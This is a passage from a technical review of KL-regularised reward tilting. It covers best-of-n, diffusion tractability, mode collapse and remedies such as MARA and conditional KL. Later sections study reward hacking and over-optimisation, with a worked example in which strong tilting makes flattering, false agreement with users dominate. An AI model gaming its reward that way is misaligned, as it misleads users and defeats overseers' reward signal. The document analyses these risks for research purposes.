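Best-of-n obtains 91% to 93% of the possible gain in this case, but it can do worse with other reward distributions. In an example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it stays clearly below the frontier until n is about 50.

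The KL formula for best-of-n can be too high when samples tie in reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a bound that implies this happens when single outputs are likely under the base model. If the reward is a pass/fail check that half of all outputs pass, the divergence can never exceed log 2 = 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16.

With pass-or-fail rewards, best-of-n is an exact tilt. It raises the share of passes and keeps the base model's relative probabilities within the passes and within the failures. But the effective β depends on the prompt. Best-of-4 raises the pass rate from 50% to 94% for a prompt the base model passes half the time (β = 0.37), and from 0.1% to 0.4% for a much harder one (β = 0.72). Best-of-n therefore tilts hard prompts less than easy ones, whereas GRPO tilts them more.

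Two variants aim at p* more directly. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates at random, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that this method's trade-off between reward and KL is practically the same as the optimal tilt's. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its divergence from p* shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but n may have to be large before the two distributions are close. In the earlier two-output model, where B has base probability 0.1, p* at β = 0.25 gives B 86% of the time and soft best-of-16 gives it 70%.

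All these methods need a lot of computation when p* is far from the base model. Best-of-n needs about e^(K+1) samples to reach a KL divergence of K, or about 60,000 for K = 10. Guidance is meant to avoid this exponential growth, and for some rewards an exact method does avoid it.

### Which tilts are tractable

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, ask which rewards allow a sampler to draw from p* in polynomial time if it can query the base model's exact score at every noise level. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of dimensions and the other measures of the problem's size.

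Linear rewards are easy. If r(x) = b · x, then adding noise to the tilted distribution gives a distribution whose score is

b/(βt) + S_t( x + (1 − t)² b/(βt) ),

where S_t is the base model's score at time t. The formula holds because multiplying a Gaussian noise distribution by the exponential of a linear function only shifts it. The sampler evaluates the existing network at a shifted input, adds a constant and otherwise runs as usual. It needs no guesses about the ending, and it weights distant modes correctly.

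Linear tilts can also be combined to handle other rewards. For a convex quadratic reward, exp(r/β) is a Gaussian average of exponentials of linear functions, so p* is a mixture of linear tilts. Moitra and colleagues estimate the mixture weights on a grid, draw one linear tilt according to these weights, and sample from that tilt. The grid size grows exponentially with the rank of the quadratic (the number of directions it depends on), so the rank has to be small.

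In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, the same team extended this to any sufficiently smooth convex reward that depends on only k directions. Their algorithm bounds the reward from above with a smooth function built from tangent planes. Tilting by that function gives a mixture of linear tilts, and rejection sampling corrects for the difference between the function and the reward. The algorithm needs at most (1 + 4LR)^k planes, where L bounds the steepness of r/β and R bounds the range of the k coordinates. With LR = 5, the limit is 21 planes for one direction, 441 for two and about 17 trillion for ten.

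Tilting by a concave reward can be intractable even when the reward depends on a single direction. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 can, since 3 + 2 = 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. The base model assigns each of d numbers to a group by a fair coin flip, and the reward at β = 1 is −(d + 5) times the squared difference between the two sums. An equal split has a reward of 0. For the list above, the next best split has a difference of 2 and a reward of −44.

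There are 2^d ways to split the list, but each unequal split has a weight of at most e^(−(d+5)), so the unequal splits together weigh less than one equal split. If an equal split exists, more than 99% of samples from p* are equal splits. A fast sampler for p*, even an approximate one, would therefore solve the partition problem. That problem is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

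The base model here is a row of coin flips, about the easiest distribution there is to sample from. The reward is a squared distance with a minus sign, the same kind as in Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian example, where p* has a simple formula. Neither the base nor the reward is difficult alone; the combination is. (The concave case becomes tractable if Wasserstein distance replaces KL.)

### What hardness means for trained models

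The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every base model and every concave reward. It also applies to fine-tuning, because a short training run guaranteed to reach p* would solve the partition problem too. This is consistent with the proof that the optimal control is the only critical point of Adjoint Matching's loss, because finding that control may take exponential time, or representing it may take an exponentially large network.

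It does not follow that tilting any particular image or language model is hard. The hard instances need exponentially large reward coefficients, and the partition problem is easy when its numbers are small. Moitra and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the coefficients either, but they have not proved it for concave rewards of low rank. (For convex quadratics of unrestricted rank, they have.)

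With rewards between 0 and 1, rejection sampling draws exactly from p* using an average of at most e^(1/β) base samples for each one it keeps, however complicated the reward is. This bound is about 55 samples at β = 0.25, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 72 billion at β = 0.04. For a pass-or-fail reward, the average is also at most 1/A, where A is the base model's pass rate. Rejection sampling is therefore practical for mild tilts, and for tilts towards outputs the base model already produces fairly often, even if e^(1/β) is large.

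The positive results don't automatically transfer either. Learned reward models are neither linear nor convex functions of a few directions, and real networks only approximate the score. Moitra and colleagues point out that a network's errors are small on average over the base model's states, but a tilted sampler may visit other states. For example, with a standard Gaussian base, reward x and β = 0.1, the linear formula requires the sampler at t = 0.1 to evaluate the network about 90 standard deviations from the states it was trained on.

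## Loss of diversity when the target is reached exactly

Even a sampler that drew from the tilted distribution p* exactly could give much the same answer every time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that lost variety often comes from the optimum itself, though researchers usually blame too little exploration or flaws in the training algorithm. At common settings, p* puts most of its probability on one kind of good answer, so a model that has lost its variety may have matched p* correctly.

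They call a target diverse if every high-reward output has a high probability. The odds formula shows that small differences in reward are enough to prevent this. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and one earns 0.1 more reward, p* at β = 0.01 favours it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the odds are about 10⁴³ to 1. In one of their chat experiments, average rewards ranged from 11 to 16, so a gap of 0.1 there is weak evidence of a difference in quality.

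Diversity can be low even when all correct answers get the same reward, because tilting preserves their relative probabilities under the base model. If one of two correct answers is 1,000 times rarer than the other under the base model, it stays 1,000 times rarer at every β. A sample of 100 correct answers would then have about a 10% chance of including it.

When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely under p*. In one of the team's examples, a common answer has reward 0.75 and a rarer one has reward 1, and their base log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. The common answer is 4 times as likely as the rare one at β = 0.5, while the rare one is ten billion times as likely as the common one at β = 0.01. Lowering β therefore moves most of the probability from the common answer to the rare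 one, and only a fairly narrow range of β gives both a substantial share.

### Switching to forward KL

If a model is flexible enough to match the target, minimising either reverse or forward KL leads to that target, so switching to forward KL does not make the result more diverse. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering" because of how they behave when a simple distribution, such as a single Gaussian, is fitted to a target with several peaks. In that case, minimising reverse KL settles on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads the distribution over all of them.

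In reward fine-tuning, moreover, the KL term measures distance from the base model, so reversing it changes the target. With the penalty β · KL(p_base ‖ p), the optimum within the base model's range is

p(x) = β p_base(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. (GRPO's stationary policy has this form, with standardised rewards.) Outputs with equal rewards are again multiplied by the same factor, so the answer that was 1,000 times rarer stays that way. The same is true of any penalty from the f-divergence family, which includes both KLs and which *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) recommends exploring as a remedy.

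Forward KL softens the effect of unequal rewards. For two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards 1 and 0.9, the odds at β = 0.01 are 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. The higher-reward output still gets 95% of the probability.

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, another 2026 paper, does attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, arguing that training reinforces the first good solution it finds. Its method approximately minimises a forward KL from a target distribution over sampled answers, so this KL measures distance from the target, not from the base model. This could help a model that would otherwise miss part of its target, but it cannot add variety that the target lacks.

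### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that all good answers become equally likely, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It works as follows in each batch of samples:

1. Choose a threshold τ, and count an answer as good if its reward is at least τ. If the scale of the reward offers no natural threshold, use an upper percentile of the batch.
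2. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest base probability as the anchor z.
3. Leave the rewards of the other answers below τ unchanged, and give each good answer x the reward r(z) + β log( p_base(z) / p_base(x) ).
4. Train as usual on the new rewards.

Tilting by the new reward gives every good answer the same weight as the anchor z, p_base(z) exp(r(z)/β). In the earlier three-output example, the base probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two outputs are good. At β = 0.5, MARA raises the reward of the rarest output from 1 to 1.35, which changes the target probabilities from 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25 to 0.19, 0.40 and 0.40. The extra reward is small when β is small. For an answer 1,000 times rarer than the anchor, it is only 0.007 at β = 0.001.

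The 2025 preprint *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* tests MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward of 1. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model settled on a single answer in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, it gave the two numbers about equally often in many runs.

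This is good evidence for the remedy but weaker evidence for the diagnosis. The rewards are equal, so p* keeps the base model's odds and cannot explain why some runs settled on 2, the less likely answer. Training must have removed diversity that the target contained.

The second task was open-ended chat, with rewards from a learned reward model. The team built MARA on the baseline, RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers.

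| Method | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a fairly clear gain in distinct answers. Every method had lower semantic diversity than the base model.

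In the third task, a chemical language model searched for molecules that bind to a target and are easy to make. At a reward threshold of 0.80, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules on one version of the task, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, the standard method. But MARA found fewer structurally different groups, 59 compared with 67. This can happen because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, many of which can be structurally similar.

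This problem is more serious for free-form text. A check of only the final answer accepts a clear solution, but also the same solution with a paragraph of nonsense in the middle. Far more texts contain nonsense than don't, so a uniform distribution over accepted texts would consist almost entirely of bad ones. In practice, training stays far from this optimum because it starts from the base model and adjusts only the answers it samples. This is probably part of why MARA works on such tasks.

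### Rewarding outcomes in proportion

Another remedy works on outcomes, such as a final answer or a finished molecule, instead of individual texts. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the feedback loop by which training without a penalty makes frequent successes more frequent. They call collapse inevitable, even with a KL penalty, as long as expected reward remains the objective. This claim is too strong, because adding the penalty changes the objective, and the new objective's optimum, p*, has finite odds.

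Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the current probability of that outcome. The stationary distribution, without a KL penalty, is then

p(o) = r(o) / Σ r(o′),

for rewards that are never negative. Outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 get 53% and 47%, and the base model's odds disappear altogether. But the target depends on how many poor outcomes there are. If ten outcomes earn 1 and a million earn 0.01, the ten good ones together get 0.1% of the probability. The method therefore suits rewards that are zero for bad outcomes.

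Sinha and colleagues tested inverse scaling on HypoSpace, a set of problems with many valid hypotheses and a complete list of them. GRPO's samples recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid block structures and 10% of the valid Boolean programs. With inverse scaling, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. Inverse scaling estimates an outcome's probability from how often it occurs in a group of samples, so if all the outcomes in a group differ, it scales them equally and has no effect.

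The team also reports large gains on molecules, but the baseline is puzzling. On the ALL-AMIDE task, REINVENT found only one molecule above the 0.80 threshold in 5,000 evaluations, whereas it found 5,433 in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two set-ups must differ greatly.

### Full support and useful spread

Other researchers maintain that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to plant errors in mathematical solutions and another to find them. The first model has to keep producing many kinds of error, so they add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. They argue that the optimum then gives every possible output nonzero probability.

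The argument is correct about support (the set of outputs with nonzero probability), which p* shares with the base model when rewards are finite. But an output with probability 10⁻⁴³ is still in the support, and nobody will ever sample it. A KL penalty therefore keeps every output possible without guaranteeing how many different outputs a user will see.

The entropy bonus contributes something that the KL penalty does not. With a bonus of strength c, the optimum is proportional to

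p_base(x)^(β/(β+c)) · exp( r(x)/(β+c) ),

so at c = β the odds between two equally good answers shrink from 1,000 to 1 to about 32 to 1. Bad answers become more even too, and differences in reward still have an exponential effect.

### Measuring variety among correct answers

Total entropy is a poor measure of useful variety. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split total entropy into three parts: uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, variety among correct answers and variety among wrong ones. In their experiments, the wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of the correct ones. For example, if wrong answers have an entropy of 60 and correct answers 20, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% cuts the total from 49 to 29 without reducing variety among correct answers.

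d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measure that variety directly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their benchmark, ModeBench, has problems with many solutions, such as colouring a graph, and its checking programs identify which solution an answer contains. If a share q_c of the correct answers contains solution c, their measure is

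1 − Σ q_c²,

the probability that two correct answers contain different solutions. It is 0.5 for two equally common solutions and 0.002 for two solutions at odds of 1,000 to 1.

The measure fell in 14 of 15 comparisons when the team trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem. On Python problems, the base model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and the trained models did so for as few as 22. The strongest commercial models also give repetitive answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 attempts at a set of graph problems correctly, but eight attempts at a problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. It is unknown how much of this repetition comes from reward training, because the comparison did not include the model's base version.

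In the team's experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a stronger KL penalty preserved more variety but lowered pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found the same trade-off between variety and accuracy in a small model that finds paths through graphs.

d'Aliberti and colleagues did better on average by storing one example of each solution found in training and rehearsing all of them equally. When they combined replay with an algorithm called MaxRL, pass@8 was 90% higher than with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and the effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as large. Those figures include the effect of switching to MaxRL, but replay also improved accuracy and variety on average when the algorithm stayed the same. Replay spreads probability over solutions instead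 of texts, which avoids MARA's problem with nonsense, but it needs a program that can tell solutions apart. It also cannot rehearse a solution that training never samples. On the Python problems and one other kind, the base model was already so varied that a KL penalty worked better.

### Losses that the target does not explain

*The Choice of Divergence* reports that training on verifiable rewards often raises accuracy on a single try but lowers pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. The tilted distribution cannot cause this drop, because tilting by a pass-or-fail reward raises the pass rate, and therefore pass@k for every k, on every prompt that the base model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For example, a base pass rate of 1% gives a pass@100 of 63%. At β = 0.25, the tilted pass rate is 36%, and pass@100 is practically 100%. If pass@k measured with the same pass-or-fail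 check falls below the base model's, training has not reached p* on some prompts.

Huang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to sampling noise. Suppose a model gives each of two equally good answers half the time, and noise in each update moves the split by ten points in a random direction. The split stays even on average, but the first update lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever way the split moves. Over many updates, the split can drift until the model gives only one answer. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, provided entropy is a concave function along each update.

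Such drift would explain why some runs in the number task settled on 2. It also fits what Wang and colleagues found: their path-finding model kept losing variety after it had reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. Their basic algorithm rewards every correct path without subtracting an average reward, so sampling noise keeps changing the model even when it makes no mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that subtracting an average reward slows the fall in entropy.

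Their remedy, conditional KL, is easiest to understand from the ordinary penalty. Let P be the fine-tuned model's pass rate and P₀ the base model's, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be the fine-tuned model's distributions over correct and wrong answers. Then

KL(p ‖ p_base) = KL(P ‖ P₀) + P · KL(p⁺ ‖ p⁺_base) + (1 − P) · KL(p⁻ ‖ p⁻_base),

where KL(P ‖ P₀) compares the two pass rates. The ordinary penalty thus makes higher accuracy costly in itself. Conditional KL penalises only KL(p⁺ ‖ p⁺_base), the change in the proportions among correct answers.

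To estimate it, the algorithm computes log(p/p_base) for each correct answer in a group and subtracts the average of these values. If three correct answers have values of 1.0, 1.0 and 2.5, the average is 1.5. The third answer loses 1.0β of reward, and the other two gain 0.5β each. Wrong answers get no adjustment.

With an exact optimiser, any positive β would lead to the filtered model (the base model with its failures discarded), so β affects only how strongly training resists drift. The answer that was 1,000 times rarer stays 1,000 times rarer, so conditional KL preserves existing variety but doesn't add any.

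Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for up to 20 passes through the MATH problem set. A conditional KL penalty of 1 and an ordinary KL penalty of 0.3 preserved similar variety among correct answers, but the conditional penalty gave consistently higher accuracy. Training without any penalty did well on problems like the training set but collapsed on Apex2025, a much harder set. Some variety was lost even with the conditional penalty, because updates to one answer also affect others through the shared network.

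### Does reward training only sharpen the base model?

Researchers also disagree about whether reward training teaches a model anything or only makes it more confident in what it already prefers. Tomihari and Sato recount that some researchers found base models overtake reward-trained ones when both get enough attempts, while others found that models given prolonged reward training stay ahead even then.

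Sharpening the base distribution can raise accuracy even without an external reward. When Tomihari and Sato sampled approximately from the base distribution of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised to the fourth power, the model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 51% to 71%. Accuracy changes with the exponent at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and the base model's log-probability, so the gain depends on likelier answers being right more often. A randomly initialised model gained nothing.

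In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used one framework to train some models to maximise the base model's log-probability (sharpening) and others to maximise correctness. On the same 500 problems, the sharpened Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint and then fell to 19.6%, while training on correctness reached 66.9% and stayed there. The sharpening reward kept rising during the collapse, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimiser. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so the most likely texts are very short. When they removed this advantage by fixing the length, the final accuracy was 60.0%.

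With a stronger model and harder competition problems, training on correctness also improved pass@k, and sampling methods that sharpen the base distribution did worse than ordinary sampling. Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening cannot explain the gains from task rewards.

That argument is convincing if sharpening means raising whatever the base model already prefers. Raising probabilities to the fourth power turns odds of 1,000 to 1 between two correct answers into a trillion to 1, whereas a pass-or-fail tilt leaves those odds unchanged and only moves probability from wrong answers to right ones. But some people use "sharpening" to mean that reward training cannot produce anything the base model could not. This is true of p* by construction, and better scores at a limited number of attempts do not refute it. Still, a user is unlikely to see an answer that the base model gives once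 in a million attempts, so making it common is a real gain.

### When the base model's odds are worth keeping

Keeping the base model's odds makes sense when they carry information that the reward lacks. If two diseases explain a patient's symptoms equally well and one is 1,000 times rarer, a model that names them equally often is misleading. On the Bayesian reading, preserving the odds is right here, as long as they reflect how common the diseases are. The same applies to style. A correctness check gives a readable proof and a bizarre one the same score, so only the base model's odds favor the readable one. d'Aliberti and colleagues note that an unusual solution can also be risky or costly even though it passes the check.

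The base model's odds are less useful in a search for new hypotheses or drug candidates, where people want to try several different options and the odds may reflect little more than how often something appeared in the training data. It is reasonable in such a search to make distinct solutions more equally likely. A reward that scores one output at a time cannot account for variety across outputs. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues partly blame such rewards for the near-identical pictures that image models produce late in GRPO training.

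A single model may need both. *SAGE*, a 2026 method, keeps the KL penalty because removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, but changes the distribution the penalty ties the model to. It favours less common lines of reasoning where several look plausible, and keeps the stabilising effect of the original penalty elsewhere.

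## What tilting does when the reward is wrong

The case for the tilted distribution p* so far is based on the assumption that the reward is correct. But a learned reward model only approximates what people want, so its score is r = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error. Whether tilting is safe depends mostly on how large X can get and whether it correlates with particular kinds of output.

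### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose V and X are independent standard Gaussians under the base model. As in the earlier Gaussian example, tilting shifts the mean of each by λ = 1/β, and each shift contributes λ²/2 to the KL divergence. The true value therefore rises by λ and the score by 2λ, for a total KL divergence of λ². At β = 0.5, the score rises by 4 but the true value by only 2.

At a given β, this kind of error leaves V with the same distribution as a perfect reward would, but the tilt uses more KL divergence. For the same divergence, a perfect reward would raise the true value by √(2·KL), while the noisy one raises it by √KL, about 29% less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for Gaussians: the true value rises by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) times any gain in score.

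*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the favorable result beyond Gaussians. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) If V and X are independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values thin out at least exponentially fast, and V has no upper limit, then the average true value under p* grows without limit as β approaches zero. Strictly, the theorem needs tails that thin out faster than exponentially, because an exponentially distributed error with mean 1 makes Z infinite at every β ≤ 1, and p* then does not exist.

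### Errors with heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, one base output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A fine-tuned model could produce outputs with errors above t with probability t^(−0.8) and otherwise keep the base model's proportions.

| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | Gain in average score | KL from base |
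|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.4% | 6.0 | 0.06 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 |
| 10⁹ | 0.000006% | 95 | 0.000003 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, some models have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The true value does not change, because outputs with huge errors are otherwise typical. Raising the probability of a score above t from q to a small m adds about m · t to the average score but only about m · log(m/q) to the KL, and the logarithm grows too slowly as t increases to offset the gain. A chi-squared penalty would be far larger for the same change.

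The penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any β. The formula for p* also does not define a distribution, because Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed score, however large β is.

Real texts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and Z is finite. But a finite Z does not prevent one output from dominating p*. Suppose one output has a score of 1,000 and a base probability of one in a billion, and all other scores are near zero. At β = 1, tilting multiplies its odds by e^1000, and p* produces practically nothing else. The KL divergence of p* from the base model is then large, at 20.7, but the table shows that even a strict limit on KL would not have prevented the hacking.

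Kwa and colleagues checked whether two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, behave like this. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL but only about 0.026 to the average score. This is reassuring about those two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

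### Errors that favour particular outputs

Independent, light-tailed error cannot make things worse, yet reward hacking is common. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice the error depends on the true value. It's easy to see how that would cause trouble. Suppose a base model gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% and a flattering, false one 0.1%. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Exact tilting then gives:

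| β | Ordinary | Good | Flattering | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 27% | 61% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 39% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

The score keeps rising down the table, while the true value rises and then collapses. Researchers call the second phase over-optimisation. It is a property of p* itself, unlike the damage that estimation error causes in guided sampling, so a better sampler would reproduce it more accurately.

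*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that, as tilting gets stronger, the average true value either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. This holds for exact tilts when true value first rises and then falls with score, as it does here, but the paper states it for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If we add a fourth kind of answer with base probability 10⁻⁸, score 3 and true value 2, the average true value rises, falls to about −0.8, and rises again towards 2. The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using outputs with both a proxy score and a true score, so it works best when there is only one turning point.

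There is also an exact formula for what tilting does to any particular behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, let g(x) measure the behaviour and prove that

E_{p*}[g] − E_{p_base}[g] = Cov_{p_base}( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z.

Tilting makes a behaviour more common exactly when the outputs that show it have a higher average exp(r/β) than those that don't. When tilting is weak, this amounts to having a higher average reward, but when it is strong, a few very high rewards can determine which average is higher.

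Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. The reward is 0.5 for every answer that corrects the user, 0 for 99% of the agreeing answers, and 3 for the other 1%. Agreeing answers have a much lower average reward, and mild tilting (β = 1) reduces their share to 15%. Stronger tilting (β = 0.25) raises it to 98%, so a developer who tested only mild tilting would wrongly conclude that tilting with this reward makes the model agree less.

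Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because they instructed the generating models to agree or to correct, the measured score gaps may differ from those among a model's spontaneous answers.

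Shapira and colleagues also derive a repair to the reward. Let m₁ be the base model's average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among correcting ones. If m₁ is larger, subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer keeps agreement at the base model's rate, and the resulting distribution is otherwise as close as possible to the original p*. In the example at β = 0.25, the penalty is 1.35. They have not tested this repair, and it needs an agreement detector that the model cannot learn to fool during training.

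### Measurements of over-optimisation

The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues. Human ratings are expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and the team optimised against the proxies. With d = √KL, the gain in the stand-in's score fitted

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

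where a and b depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that, which is four times the KL. The team fitted this curve to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, over-optimised less.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no higher true score, and the penalty acted like early stopping. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, and later work gives some reason to think the penalty can do more. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with an entropy bonus that does not refer to a base model. On Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, the KL penalty kept training stable. With the entropy bonus, the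 2.8-billion model over-optimised badly at divergences where the other two did not, and clipping each update to a tiny range did not prevent it.

So how far can one safely go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Nobody has any information about the rest. The best of N Gaussian draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, which leads to the bound

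gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the limit on KL. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), a looser limit only leaves more room to exploit errors. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful limit on KL from 7.1 to 13.3 and the largest possible gain by 37%.

Their experiments include the most direct test of tilting. They took 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, weighted them by the exponential of the proxy score, and measured the true reward with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.1% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 79.5% for √M. A plain log M did almost as well, at 98.8%, so the data firmly support slow growth but not that exact formula. With 8,192 responses, the divergence cannot exceed 9.0, so very strong tilts remain untested.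 As in the work by Gao and colleagues, a reward model stood in for human judgment, so the experiments would not reveal any mistakes that reward models share.

### Limiting how much any output can gain

If rewards span a range R, the odds formula implies that tilting can multiply the odds of one output relative to another by at most exp(R/β), so no behaviour's total probability can grow by more than that factor. When R/β = 10, a behaviour with probability one in a billion under the base model has probability at most about 2 in 100,000 under p*. When R/β = 20, the bound is 49%, which offers little protection.

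Capping the score can raise the average true value as well as limit the damage. In the flattery example, capping all scores at 1 gives flattering answers the same score as good ones, so they stay 100 times rarer at every β. The average true value then climbs to 0.98 as β falls. This works only because the cap is exactly where the reward model starts to go wrong.

The cap also has to apply to each output's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that if training limits only the average score, a model with heavy-tailed errors can reach that limit with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. Extreme rewards are also sometimes real. If a trading program's rewards were capped, a ruinous loss would be penalized no more than a large one.

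A quantiliser limits the gain without looking at the size of the reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximise a goal. A quantiliser ranks the base model's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q in their base proportions. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the base model causes some expected amount of harm, the quantiliser causes at most 1/q times as much, however badly the score and the harm are related. (Best-of-n gives the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.)

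With the Gaussian value and error from before, a quantiliser at q = 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 and raises the true value by 1.88. The exact tilt at the same divergence raises it by 2.15. If there is also a harmful output with a base probability of one in a billion and a score of 10, the tilt produces it 2% of the time and the quantiliser at most once in ten million. The lower risk seems worth giving up an eighth of the gain.

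In the flattery example, q = 10% gives good answers 99% of the time, but q = 0.1% gives only flattery. So a quantiliser still needs a sensible q, and it doesn't help if people want something the base model would do once in a trillion attempts. Heavy-tailed error also weakens a quantiliser. Kwa and colleagues show that if we keep only outputs with scores above a threshold, and the error is independent of the value and sufficiently heavier-tailed, the average true value falls back to the base level, but no lower, as the threshold rises.

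### A base model that only imitates

These guarantees are relative to the base model, so they depend on the base model being safe. A pre-trained language model is at best an imitation of people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a model kept close to such an imitation may still behave unlike the people it imitates.

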